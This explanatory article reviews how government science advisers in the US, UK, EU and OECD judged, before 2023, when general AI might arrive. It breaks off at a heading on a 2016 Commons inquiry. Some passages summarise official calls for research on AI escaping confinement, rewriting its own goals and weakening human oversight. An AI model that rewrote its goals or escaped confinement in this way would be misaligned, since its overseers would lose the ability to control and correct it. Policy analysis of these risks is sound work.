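# What government science advisers believed before 2023 about when general AI would arrive

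## Who advised governments on AI and what they meant by general AI

In 2016 science advisers to the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom published their first large reports on artificial intelligence (AI). Advisers to the European Commission followed, as did the staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. They wrote mostly about current issues, such as self-driving cars, biased algorithms, lost jobs and the use of personal data. They wrote much less, if anything, about general AI, meaning a machine as capable as a person at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than that.

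A government that expects general AI in ten years has reason to act differently from one that expects it in eighty. The White House said in October 2016 that general AI was at least decades away and that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The other bodies did not necessarily share this belief, so their reports have to be checked separately.

### Narrow AI and general AI

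The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the main American report, gives the clearest definitions. It uses *narrow AI* for systems that handle one specific kind of task, such as translation, image recognition or a strategic game. *General AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a "notional future AI system" that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A program that could play Go, translate contracts and learn bookkeeping from a textbook, each as well as a competent person, would not fully qualify unless it could also do everything else that people do with their minds. It would not have to be conscious or work as a brain does, since the definition covers only behaviour.

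*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016), a companion document from the same month, defines general AI more loosely, as AI that "functions well across a variety of cognitive domains". A machine could do that for years before it equalled people in all domains. Two people who expect the technology to develop in the same way may therefore give different dates for general AI because they use different definitions.

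Every working system in 2016 was narrow. The most famous was AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, which in March of that year beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one at the board game Go. The research plan noted that people had called AlphaGo "superhuman", along with Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It still classed both as narrow, because engineers would have to rebuild much of either system to use it on a wider range of problems. It also noted that AlphaGo learned differently from people, since a master-level player has played a few thousand games, while a person would need hundreds of years to play as many as AlphaGo's training required.

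According to the National Science and Technology Council, the best system's error rate in one popular image recognition contest fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, against about 5 percent for people. The human figure is less certain than it looks, because the research plan's source for it is a blog post by the researcher Andrej Karpathy about competing against such a system himself. The gains came from deep learning, a method in which many layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, adjust themselves to large amounts of data. The speed of the gains surprised even experts. The National Science and Technology Council listed the years in which machines first passed human performance as 1997 for chess, 2011 for trivia, 2013 for Atari games, 2015 for image and speech recognition and 2016 for Go, and thought the pace was increasing.

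The same officials also listed the systems' limits. Image recognition depended on people labelling thousands of examples by hand, and a trained model could, with high confidence, mislabel a picture that looked like random noise to a person. Speech systems worked poorly with heavy accents, children's voices and noisy rooms. In one test on lymph node images, an AI system misjudged 7.5 percent of cases and a human pathologist 3.5 percent, but together they misjudged only 0.5 percent.

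In the Government Office for Science's *Artificial intelligence*, published in late 2016, British advisers drew a milder lesson from AlphaGo, which was that AI can teach people new ways to think. As evidence, they cited a tweet by DeepMind's chief executive about Lee's unbroken run of wins after the match. They described AI as analysing data to model some aspect of the world, then using the models to predict events. That description fits a spam filter or a motorway traffic system very well, but it leaves no obvious place for general AI.

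### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A superintelligent system would far outdo the best physicists, generals, novelists and programmers at their own work. AlphaGo is not superintelligent, because it exceeds people at only one game.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an *intelligence explosion*, in which people have a sufficiently capable AI design a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. Whether progress explodes depends on how long each round takes. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which stays under two years however many rounds there are. If each round takes a full year, ten rounds take ten years, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress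 slows down. The National Science and Technology Council described the fast case but doubted it. In a footnote, its officials wrote that it was far from certain that explosive growth was likely, "or even possible", and thought it just as plausible that machine intelligence would keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

Someone who expects general AI in 2050 may therefore expect superintelligence in 2052, in 2100 or never. The first date is at most the earliest possible date for the second. An intelligence explosion could in principle start before any machine met the strict definition of general AI, because it needs a system that is good at designing AI, and such a system might still be poor at much else that people do.

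These ideas reached a wide public shortly before the advisers began writing. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that such a machine might pursue goals harmful to people and that they might be unable to stop it. That October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with such risks, invited AI researchers to a meeting in Puerto Rico, and many of them signed an open letter supporting research to keep AI safe and beneficial.

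The White House officials discussed the fears in a short passage that referred to "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" without naming anyone. Of Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, only Musk fits that description. The National Science and Technology Council's report names Bostrom in a footnote, but as co-author of a survey of researchers.

### What "decades away" can mean

In this field, a *timeline* is a belief about when general AI will arrive. It is best stated as a probability for each date, because a single year leaves out most of the belief. For example, an imaginary forecaster in 2016 might give general AI a 10 percent chance of existing by 2036, 50 percent by 2056 and 90 percent by 2096. All three dates are decades after 2016, so the forecaster could truthfully say general AI is "decades away" and mean any of them.

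If the phrase means the median date, it refers to 2056, with half of the probability falling before that year. If it means the earliest likely date, it refers to 2036, and arrival before then would be a surprise, with a one in ten chance. If it means the date by which general AI will almost certainly have arrived, it refers to 2096. A minister who mistakes the median for the earliest date will plan on having no general AI before 2056, and by the forecaster's own estimate that plan has an even chance of failing.

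The White House phrase "at least decades" reads most naturally as an earliest date, with no probability attached. Surveys of researchers usually report medians. Many of them also ask about *high-level machine intelligence*, which means roughly human-level AI but is defined differently from survey to survey, so their dates can't be directly converted into dates for general AI as the White House defined it.

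### The advisers and the force of their advice

Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976. It advises the president on policy and budgets involving science and technology, and presents the president's science policy to the outside world. In 2016 its director, John Holdren, was also an Assistant to the President and managed the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which federal agencies coordinate their science policy. An NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI, formed that May, wrote the main report. Its members came from across the government, including the Treasury and the Central Intelligence Agency. The more senior Committee on Technology reviewed the report and concurred with it.

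Neither OSTP nor the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) makes law. The research plan came from a task force under NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, and the NSTC stated in the plan that it does not set policy on the research or use of AI. The plan gives objectives for federally funded research, and agencies choose their own priorities within them. But OSTP is part of the Executive Office of the President, and Holdren and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, both signed the main report's covering letter. An outside reader could fairly take the report as the view of the Obama administration as well as of its advisers.

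The British arrangement puts more distance between adviser and politician. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, a civil servant who reports to the Cabinet Secretary and the prime minister. The office is small, with about 60 permanent staff and a budget of £4.6 million for 2016–17, according to *A Short Guide to the Government Office for Science* (2017) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. It advises the prime minister and the Cabinet, and coordinates more than 20 chief scientific advisers in the departments. It has no direct part in decisions on research funding. Its Foresight studies look 50 to 80 years ahead, but the 2016 AI paper came out of a different strand of work.

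That paper also shows why it matters whose views each part gives, since a minister's foreword can commit the government in a way that an adviser's list of options cannot. Matt Hancock, then minister for digital and culture, wrote the foreword, which compared AI to the steam engine. The main text gives the views of the Chief Scientific Adviser, Sir Mark Walport, who signed the introduction with Mark Sedwill, the senior official at the Home Office. The Government Office for Science listed ideas such as an ombudsman and ethical review boards, but added that none of them was "currently suggested as government policy".

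Parliamentary committees are a third source of advice. Their members are legislators who scrutinise the government and make recommendations that it may reject. In February 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a Council of Ethics, a proposal that Walport's paper mentions in a footnote but does not adopt. The committee also questions the government's advisers. In January 2017, according to the National Audit Office, the Chief Scientific Adviser told its members that outside experts did some of his office's work for free. A committee's statements about general AI are therefore not evidence of what GO-Science believed.

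The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies is one of several sources of advice for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. It began as a biotechnology panel in 1991 and has covered all of science and technology since 1997. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021), which renewed the group's mandate, the Commission's president appoints up to 15 members, who serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. They can propose subjects, but the responsible Commission department has to agree. Their opinions go to the president, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, and the decision does not oblige the Commission to follow them. The members who sat from 2017 included natural and social scientists, philosophers and lawyers, according to the European Commission's *President Juncker and Commissioner Moedas Appoint New EGE to advise Commission*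 (2017).

Three other bodies, closer to the Commission or to industry, gave the Commission non-binding advice. The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's own scientific service, and the European Political Strategy Centre was its in-house think tank until 2019. In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 outsiders from companies, universities and civil society to the High-Level Expert Group on AI.

The OECD secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, gathers data, writes analyses and serves committees of member governments. Its studies do not commit any government to anything. An OECD recommendation carries more weight because the member governments adopt it themselves in the OECD Council. It has no legal force, but they expect one another to act on it.

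### The main documents

- **October 2016:** the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and its companion research plan.
- **November 2016:** the Government Office for Science's paper on AI and the future of decision making.
- **December 2016:** the White House follow-up on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*.
- **March 2018:** the European Group on Ethics' statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems, and the European Political Strategy Centre's note *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*.
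- **December 2018:** the Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*.
- **April 2019:** the High-Level Expert Group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with policy and investment recommendations in June.
- **May 2019:** the OECD Council's Recommendation on AI, with the secretariat's study *Artificial Intelligence in Society* in June.
- **June 2019:** NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), the Trump administration's update of the 2016 plan.
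- **February 2022:** the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems.

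## The White House judgement of 2016 that general AI was at least decades away

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council issued two documents containing four statements about when general AI might arrive. Three are in the main report, whose covering letter is dated 12 October, and the fourth is in the companion research plan, whose letter is dated 13 October. All four suggest a distant date, but some are worded with much more certainty than others.

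| Passage | Statement on timing | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Main report, covering letter | Machines with broad intelligence at or above the human level are "very unlikely" in the next 20 years | A small chance before October 2036 |
| Main report, text | General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", by the consensus of private-sector experts | No general AI before about 2036 |
| Main report, footnote 14 | Expert opinion ranges from 2030 to centuries from now | Almost any date from 2030 on |
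| Research plan | There is "no general consensus", but most AI researchers think general AI is "still decades away" | Disagreement, with most dates after about 2036 |

Holdren and Smith made the most careful of these claims in their covering letter. They named a period and called it "very unlikely" that general AI would arrive within it, which might mean a chance of 5 or 10 percent. In the main text, the officials left out this chance and wrote that general AI would not come for at least decades. They called this the current consensus of "the private-sector expert community" and added that the Committee on Technology agreed.

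According to the footnote to that same sentence, some experts expected general AI as early as 2030, only 14 years later, which makes the consensus hard to believe. Officials could disagree with those experts, but a group that includes them has no consensus on "at least decades". The research plan says only that most researchers held this view, which is easier to support. The main report cites no poll for its consensus. In the survey of researchers that it cites in a later chapter, half gave at least even odds of general AI by 2040, four years after the letter's period ends.

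The four statements are consistent if the officials meant that most experts expected general AI after 2036, that a minority expected it sooner, and that the minority was probably wrong. This fairly moderate position leaves room for general AI in 2040 and does not point to 2080 or 2100 in particular.

### Why the officials expected a long wait

The main reason for this judgement was technical. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI, and that many decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little progress.

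The report's example of machine learning helps to show why. A company wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. Its engineers collect past log-ins, label each one as fraudulent or honest, and set some aside. They choose a model with adjustable parameters, often millions of them, and a formula that scores how well the model does. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the score. The engineers then test the model on the log-ins they set aside to see whether it *generalises*, which means being right about log-ins it wasn't trained on. But the model generalises only within one task. To get a model that can translate a contract, the engineers need new data, a new scoring formula, and perhaps a different kind of model.

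In footnote 12, the officials described narrow AI as a set of separate problems, which researchers solved with a common toolkit plus some algorithms made for each problem. Because each problem seemed to need its own method, they wrote, it had been infeasible to "generalize" any one solution into broad intelligence. On this view, the victories at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go did not amount to cumulative progress toward general AI.

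The report's chapter on self-driving cars shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Existing narrow systems could navigate and handle some kinds of perception, but a driver also has to combine these tasks and decide which takes priority. For example, a skilled driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash. American roads saw about one death for every 100 million miles driven, so a car that matched human drivers would have to handle many rare situations correctly. The officials discussed cars because they had to regulate them, and did not compare the problem with general AI. But if engineers struggled to build one ordinary skill from narrow systems, they could expect far more trouble with the full range of human skills.

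The officials also relied on leading researchers, who were optimistic that the recent rapid progress would last but reported many deep unanswered questions and "no clear path toward General AI". The researchers added that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to go from laboratory idea to mature industry. In the research plan, the National Science and Technology Council gave the World Wide Web and deep learning as examples, since both had foundations in the 1960s and needed some 30 more years of research.

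Together, these points make the best argument for a figure like 20 years, although the officials never spelled it out and the letter does not explain where its 20 years come from. If nobody had yet had the crucial idea, and such ideas take 15 years or more to mature, general AI could arrive within 20 years only if somebody had the idea almost at once. The weak point is the assumption that the crucial idea was still missing. Deep learning was already decades old in 2016, and if general AI mainly needed larger networks and more data, most of the wait was already over.

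A third reason was that earlier forecasts in the field had been too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Early forecasts about machine translation were just as wrong, and the officials judged that the technology had become usable only in the several years before 2016. They warned that it was "tempting but incorrect" to assume that a machine that solved one task had much broader abilities.

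This history supports the judgement less than it seems to. In another footnote, the National Science and Technology Council cited a review of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years. That is a good reason to distrust early dates. But the same footnote cites a large review of forecasts about technology of all kinds, which found that those reaching more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin flips. That finding also applies to the forecast "very unlikely in the next 20 years". And experts' most recent error had been to underestimate progress after 2010.

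I find the technical reason the most convincing of the three, since it named a specific obstacle that outsiders could check.

If one method began to handle many different tasks, the argument in footnote 12 would fail. Some of the researchers the officials consulted named this development as a sign to watch for. However, none of the three reasons indicates how long general AI would take to arrive. "No clear path" was a fair description of the field in 2016, but it was as consistent with a wait of 15 years as with one of 80.

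### How the officials made the report

The White House announced its work on AI on 3 May 2016 and finished the main report a little over five months later. The subcommittee in charge included 20 departments and agencies, and seven offices of the president's staff. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who was then deputy chief technology officer under Smith, co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to Smith, was its executive secretary. Felten and Lyons also published the summary of public comments. The report names no individual authors, so the sentence about "at least decades" can't be attributed to Felten or Lyons.

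The Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops with universities and other partners:

- **Seattle, 24 May:** law and governance.
- **Washington, 7 June:** AI for social good.
- **Palo Alto, 23 June:** emerging topics and benefits to society.
- **Pittsburgh, 28 June:** technology, safety and control.
- **New York, 7 July:** social and economic effects.

More than 2,000 people attended these events in person, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. A public request for information closed on 22 July with 161 responses, which the office published on 6 September. According to the National Science and Technology Council, respondents generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that time.

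The officials consulted widely for a report written so quickly, which gave them good reason to think they knew the general attitude of the field. The consultation was less suited to finding out when researchers expected general AI. The officials described no vote or poll on dates at any of the workshops. Someone who thought general AI had a one in five chance of arriving by 2036 could have attended all five workshops and agreed that there was no clear path to it.

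Other worries also influenced the mood at the workshops. In New York, Jason Furman, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". He wanted much faster innovation because productivity was growing too slowly. An economist with that concern had little reason to ask whether AI might soon become too capable.

### Obama's interview with *WIRED*

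President Barack Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *WIRED*. According to MIT News, his conversation about AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, went online on 12 October, the same date as Holdren and Smith's letter. Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor-in-chief, asked about the fears of Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, reproduced the answer.

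Obama then discussed what he called specialised AI. If a computer could play Go, he said, an algorithm that maximised profits on the New York Stock Exchange could probably be developed soon, and whoever had it first could crash the market. He said an effective, self-teaching algorithm whose only job was to penetrate the nuclear codes and launch missiles would also be a serious problem. Neither program would need general intelligence. His directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile groups and states breaking into computer systems, which he saw as an extension of existing cybersecurity work.

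Ito generally agreed, but said a few people believed there was a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. He thought it would first take "a dozen or two different breakthroughs", and that people could watch for them. For general AI to arrive in ten years, 12 breakthroughs would have to come at a rate of more than one a year, and 24 at a rate of one every five months. These rates make a ten-year date look very optimistic, but they depend on Ito's count, for which he gave no source.

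The president was talking about priorities, and his words "as much" and "yet" leave the matter open. He began the sentence with "I think my directive", which sounds like a paraphrase, so he may not have been describing a formal order. Even so, his ranking matches the committee's view that superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. He was also close to the people who ran the project. Ito praised the president's "amazing team", which included Smith and Felten.

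### What the research plan and the jobs report added

The task force that wrote the research plan worked under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The task force received the assignment on 15 June and finished in four months.

The National Science and Technology Council's plan also treated general AI as far off, but used the long wait as a reason to start funding research towards it. The plan listed general-purpose AI among the subjects that deserved long-term federal money, and said that general AI would need "a long-term, sustained research effort". Its reasoning was that the government should pay for this work because companies were unlikely to fund research with no profit in sight. In the main report, the long wait helped to explain why officials need not worry much about superintelligence.

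The plan also described the field a little more hopefully. It divided the history of AI into waves. In the first, which peaked in the 1980s, programmers wrote down experts' knowledge as "if-then" rules. In the second, from the 2000s on, machines learned from data. The task force thought the field was in the early stages of "a possible third wave", with systems that could explain their results, learn as they met new tasks, and solve new problems by generalising from experience. Yet on the same page they wrote that there had been little progress in general AI. Presumably they saw the third wave as a new research programme that had not yet produced much.

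The biggest difference concerns safety. The fourth of the plan's seven strategies deals with the safety and security of AI systems, and one of its five research topics is "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". *Value alignment* means making a system's goals match what people actually want. The task force wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which the software itself, and not a human programmer, makes substantial changes to its own code. That is the process behind an intelligence explosion. They called for research on four kinds of protection:

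- **Self-monitoring:** designs that keep checking whether the system still behaves in line with its designers' original goals.
- **Confinement:** ways to keep a system from getting out while people are still evaluating it.
- **Value learning:** methods by which a system works out its users' values, goals or intentions.
- **Stable values:** a framework of values that the system provably cannot change when it modifies itself.

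The last of these matters because a system that can rewrite its code could, in principle, also rewrite its goals. Elsewhere in the same strategy, the task force warned that programmers may give a system goals they didn't intend, because human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions. Bostrom and others had based much of their case on that problem. The plan's footnotes cite a survey of responses to catastrophic risks from general AI, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning systems.

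The Obama administration did address the subject, though a reader of the main report alone might conclude that it had nearly ignored it. The research plan calls for much of the work that people worried about superintelligence wanted, but the request takes up a single paragraph. That paragraph contains no date and no estimate of how likely self-improvement is, and it does not mention superintelligence or the loss of human control. It also assigns no money to the four subjects. An agency could follow the plan faithfully and still spend its whole safety budget on the plan's other four safety topics, such as explaining medical diagnoses or resisting cyberattacks.

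The December report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, began as a recommendation in the main October report. The National Science and Technology Council thought a separate White House group should handle the economic questions, and asked for a study of how AI and automation would affect the American job market and what policy should do about it. The study was not asked to cover general AI. The October report had already described the expected short-term effect as the automation of tasks that machines could not do before. The president's economists thought this would hit lower-wage jobs hardest and might widen the gap between more and less educated workers. These forecasts were about narrow AI and would matter regardless of when general AI arrived.

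### The JASON study for the Pentagon

JASON is an independent and traditionally secretive group of scientists that advises the US government. Its study of AI for the Department of Defense became public in January 2017, when Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017) reported on it. The scientists agreed with the White House that neural networks had brought "broad and unforeseen successes" since 2010, but that general AI had not kept up. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes them as saying "there are no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". They thought general AI's fame was out of proportion to the size of the research field and its success so far.

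JASON's idea of general AI differed somewhat from the White House's. The summary by the Federation of American Scientists describes it as a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals and act with purpose, while the White House definition left purpose out. This emphasis on purpose led JASON to warn that the Pentagon risked confusing the public by talking about autonomous weapons. "Autonomy", the scientists wrote, can mean freedom of will or action, as people have it, or the ability to follow complicated rules in response to complicated sensor data, which is closer to "automatic". Existing weapons had only the second kind of autonomy and were "not even a small step" towards the first.

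On this view, better missiles and drones are no evidence that general AI is coming. That seems right, but it doesn't show how far away general AI is. JASON was looking for machines with aims of their own, but a machine without them could do every kind of mental work for its owners and so meet the White House definition.

JASON dismissed the popular fears more sharply than the White House had. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, the scientists called fears of a threat to human existence "uninformed" at best, and wrote that human-like AI was at most a small part of what mattered to the Pentagon. They worried more about reliability. Deep neural networks worked in "almost unknowably intricate" ways, engineers had little experience of how they failed, and it was unclear whether anybody could test them to the standard that weapons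 require.

The two headlines overstate what the scientists found. The scientists saw "no present signs" of a revolution in general AI in early 2017, but that does not mean AI won't threaten humanity. They had just described a different revolution that had taken the field by surprise.

Later official advice also became more definite. In November 2019, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* told members of Congress that experts "generally agree" that general AI was "many decades" off. The 2016 research plan had reported no general consensus, and the main report had said "at least decades", which could mean as few as two. Members of Congress who read only the 2019 document would not have learned that some experts expected general AI by 2030.

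### Felten's essays on the singularity

Felten later explained some of his thinking in a series of essays, beginning with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The first two were out by 4 January 2018, when Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) recommended them. The *singularity* is the moment when machine intelligence explodes and changes human life beyond prediction. Felten called himself a "Singularity skeptic", like many computer scientists. The essays give his personal views and were written for a different purpose than the main report, but they fill in the reasoning behind its doubts about an intelligence explosion.

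Felten began by comparing savings with computing power. A savings account that pays 1 percent a year grows exponentially, because each year's gain is proportional to the balance, and it doubles about every 70 years. Computing power has also grown exponentially, doubling about every 18 months for roughly 50 years. That makes 33 doublings, or an improvement of nearly ten billion times. In both cases the doubling time stays the same. For a singularity in the mathematical sense, the doubling time has to shrink towards zero, as it does when each round of improvement takes half as long as the last. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect this, and wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially over time.

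Paul Christiano, who shares his name with a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, disagreed in a comment under the essay. He wrote that economic output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that its growth rate had risen over longer periods. The human population once grew by about 0.001 percent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent. He accepted that growth could not keep accelerating for ever, but thought the useful question was whether technology allowed growth of 10 or 100 percent a year. Most people would call that a singularity, he argued, even though no quantity became infinite. This is a good objection, and it makes the strictly mathematical argument seem rather irrelevant.

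Felten's second essay is stronger because it deals with ordinary exponential growth. Its main example is computer chess, where strength is measured in Elo points and a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time. For more than 30 years, computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings rose in nearly a straight line.

In an intelligence explosion, a machine twice as intelligent improves its successors at least twice as fast. Felten considered a case in which the speed of improvement depends on the logarithm of intelligence, so each doubling of intelligence adds only a fixed amount to the speed. If a machine with an intelligence of 1,024 units gains 10 units a year, one with 2,048 units gains 11. After a time *T*, intelligence has grown roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is only slightly faster than linear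 growth. There is no explosion in this case, even though each machine still designs a better one, as I. J. Good imagined.

In Princeton CITP's second instalment, Felten admitted that nobody could be sure whether machine design works this way, but as a specialist in the theory of how much more computers can do with more resources, he found it very plausible. He concluded that Good had been wrong to write that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the burden of proof lay with those who expected one.

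Felten showed that an intelligence explosion is open to question, but whether it is unlikely depends heavily on how one measures intelligence. In chess, a 100-point lead in Elo rating means odds of winning of about 1.8 to 1, a 200-point lead about 3 to 1, and a 1,000-point lead about 300 to 1. A straight-line rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Felten returned to how chess skill is measured in his third essay, after readers commented on the second.

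Even if he was right about the slow growth, his argument is about what happens after machines can design better machines, not about when general AI will arrive. Computer chess improved at the steady rate he described, and a computer still beat the world champion in 1997.

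## The UK Government Office for Science and its three-to-five-year horizon

The Government Office for Science published its paper on AI on 9 November 2016, four weeks after the White House reports, and reached similar priorities. The Americans had discussed superintelligence and given reasons to set it aside. The British office instead looked only three to five years ahead, a period in which hardly anybody expected general AI, so it could write about policy without saying when general AI would arrive.

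### From a seminar on law and ethics to a paper on AI

The paper grew out of a February 2016 seminar on the legal and ethical side of using AI. Mark Walport and Mark Sedwill chaired it at the British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences. According to the Government Office for Science, that discussion became the core of the paper. Officials then added the views of other experts they met at events including a closed workshop run by the innovation charity Nesta and a Royal Society session on law and governance. They kept technical detail to a minimum and did not try to survey the whole field.

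The practical aims of the meetings were to understand the legal and ethical problems that arise when government itself uses machine learning, and to find steps that government could take to deal with them. Neither aim required a view on general AI. The experts persuaded the officials to consider the safe use of AI in wider society as well. The list of sources includes lawyers, social researchers, suppliers of AI to the public sector and the machine intelligence group at Microsoft Research. It doesn't include the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which both worked on the dangers of very capable AI, but it doesn't identify everyone who came to the meetings.

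The definition of AI as a way of analysing data also pointed towards existing systems, which the advisers contrasted with older software. Most medical self-diagnosis programs, for example, follow fixed rules, so a patient who gives the same answers always gets the same result. A machine learning system changes with experience and often gives several likely results, each with an estimate of uncertainty. In deep learning, many layers of calculation lie between the data and the result, and nobody can explain the process in terms a person would understand. Much of the paper deals with the consequences of this opacity.

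The advisers wrote that they were looking ahead to a time when machine learning would be "more widespread than at present", so the main change they had in mind was that more organisations would use it. They also expected the technology to improve, since they wanted rules that could adapt to "more advanced forms of artificial intelligence", but they had no separate category for a machine that could do everything a person can.

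One passage suggests why they might not have wanted such a category. They wrote that AI is no substitute for human intelligence and is "an entirely different way of reaching conclusions". If that is right, it may not make much sense to ask when AI will reach the human level. But the White House definition of general AI covers only behaviour, so a machine that reached its conclusions in an entirely different way could still qualify.

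### What the advisers worried about

In his foreword to the paper, Matt Hancock, the digital minister, listed driverless cars, intelligent energy grids and the eradication of infectious diseases among the things AI might help with "in the near future". The main text is more cautious. Its chapter on productivity describes software that plans delivery routes for Amazon and the online grocer Ocado, drafts replies to emails and searches court records.

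The chapter on government use comes closest to a long-range forecast. The advisers thought officials would probably judge many decisions unsuitable for a machine to make alone, and that there would "always be a 'human in the loop'". They saw that this person's position would be awkward. An official who never questions the machine's advice provides no oversight, so the decision is in effect automatic, but one who overrules it may look reckless, especially if things then go badly. This is a small version of the problem of controlling a machine that is usually right. The advisers asked departments to be open about how much they relied on AI, but they did not ask whether the official's position would weaken as the machines improved.

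Bias and accountability take up most of the chapter on new challenges. In the advisers' example, a university trains a program on its past admissions decisions to assess new applicants. If earlier admissions staff were prejudiced, consciously or not, the program will repeat their prejudice. A rejected applicant may then find it hard to hold anybody responsible. A court might ask whether the program acted as a reasonable professional would have, but a program modelled on professional practice could pass that test automatically, even though it had all the profession's faults. The advisers suggested that a chief executive or other senior person might have to answer for decisions made by an organisation's algorithms.

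The advisers did not think publishing the code would solve the problem. A published program may not be the one that made a particular decision, and it may not behave on real data as its programmers expect. People who know how it works may also change their behaviour to exploit it. The advisers thought it might be more useful to examine the outcomes, and to ask whether the system achieves its purpose and whether that purpose is a good one.

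In the chapter on public trust, the advisers noted that people would probably need software to supervise other software, and that this might worry the public. They expressed the worry as the old question "who watches the watchers?" They were asking about profiling and diagnostic tests, while researchers concerned about superintelligence ask the same question about machines far more capable than their supervisors.

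General AI and superintelligence do not appear in the foreword, introduction, conclusion or annexes, or in the chapters on productivity, government, jobs, new challenges and public dialogue.

### The case for looking three to five years ahead

According to Annex A, the intention was "to look ahead 3-5 years" and identify risks for the government's wider discussion of data. Counting from 2016, that period ended between 2019 and 2021. The White House reported a range of expert opinion on when general AI would arrive, and the earliest date in that range was 2030. An adviser who expected general AI in 2030 and one who expected it in 2100 could therefore both have endorsed this paper, so the fact that it doesn't discuss when general AI would arrive is no evidence for either belief.

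The paper gives Walport's own views, so it is good evidence of which issues he thought officials should deal with in 2016. It gives no timeline for general AI, so it is no basis for attributing the American timeline to him. It is also no evidence of what his successor, Patrick Vallance, believed.

A short horizon made sense because officials were already using machine learning on satellite images of farmland and on feedback about digital services, and they needed legal advice that a discussion of superintelligence would not have provided. The advisers pointed out that if a department used deep learning to infer something a person had never meant to share, it might be unclear whether that person had consented. The European Union had just passed data protection rules that were due to take effect in 2018, so departments would have to answer that question well within the three to five years.

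A short forecast is also easier to check and correct. Readers in 2021 could see whether the advisers had identified the right problems, and the office could learn from its mistakes. Other studies were looking further ahead, including the office's own long-range Foresight studies and a joint study by the Royal Society and the British Academy, to which the office left the wider questions of data governance.

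The method's weakness is that it sorts risks by when the harm would occur, while a government also needs to know when to start preparing. If general AI might arrive in 2030 and making it safe takes 15 years of research, the work should have started in 2015. The government would then have to decide within the paper's horizon to fund research on a harm that would occur after it. The American research plan had asked for such research a month earlier, despite the view that general AI was decades away.

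The advisers didn't apply the horizon strictly, either. In the chapter on jobs, they cited an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that automation would affect 35 percent of British jobs over the next 10 to 20 years. They contrasted it with an OECD estimate that only 10 percent were at risk, with large changes to the tasks in a further 25 percent. The two OECD figures also add up to 35 percent, so much of the disagreement may be about what to count. The advisers were evidently willing to include uncertain forecasts about 2036 when the subject was employment. The White House called general AI "very unlikely" over the same 20 years, and the British advisers could have made a similar statement without looking further ahead than they already had.

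The three-to-five-year horizon was specific to this paper, not a fixed rule of the office. The office's 2023 paper *Future risks of frontier AI* set out scenarios for AI up to 2030, about seven years ahead.

### The Commons inquiry of 2016

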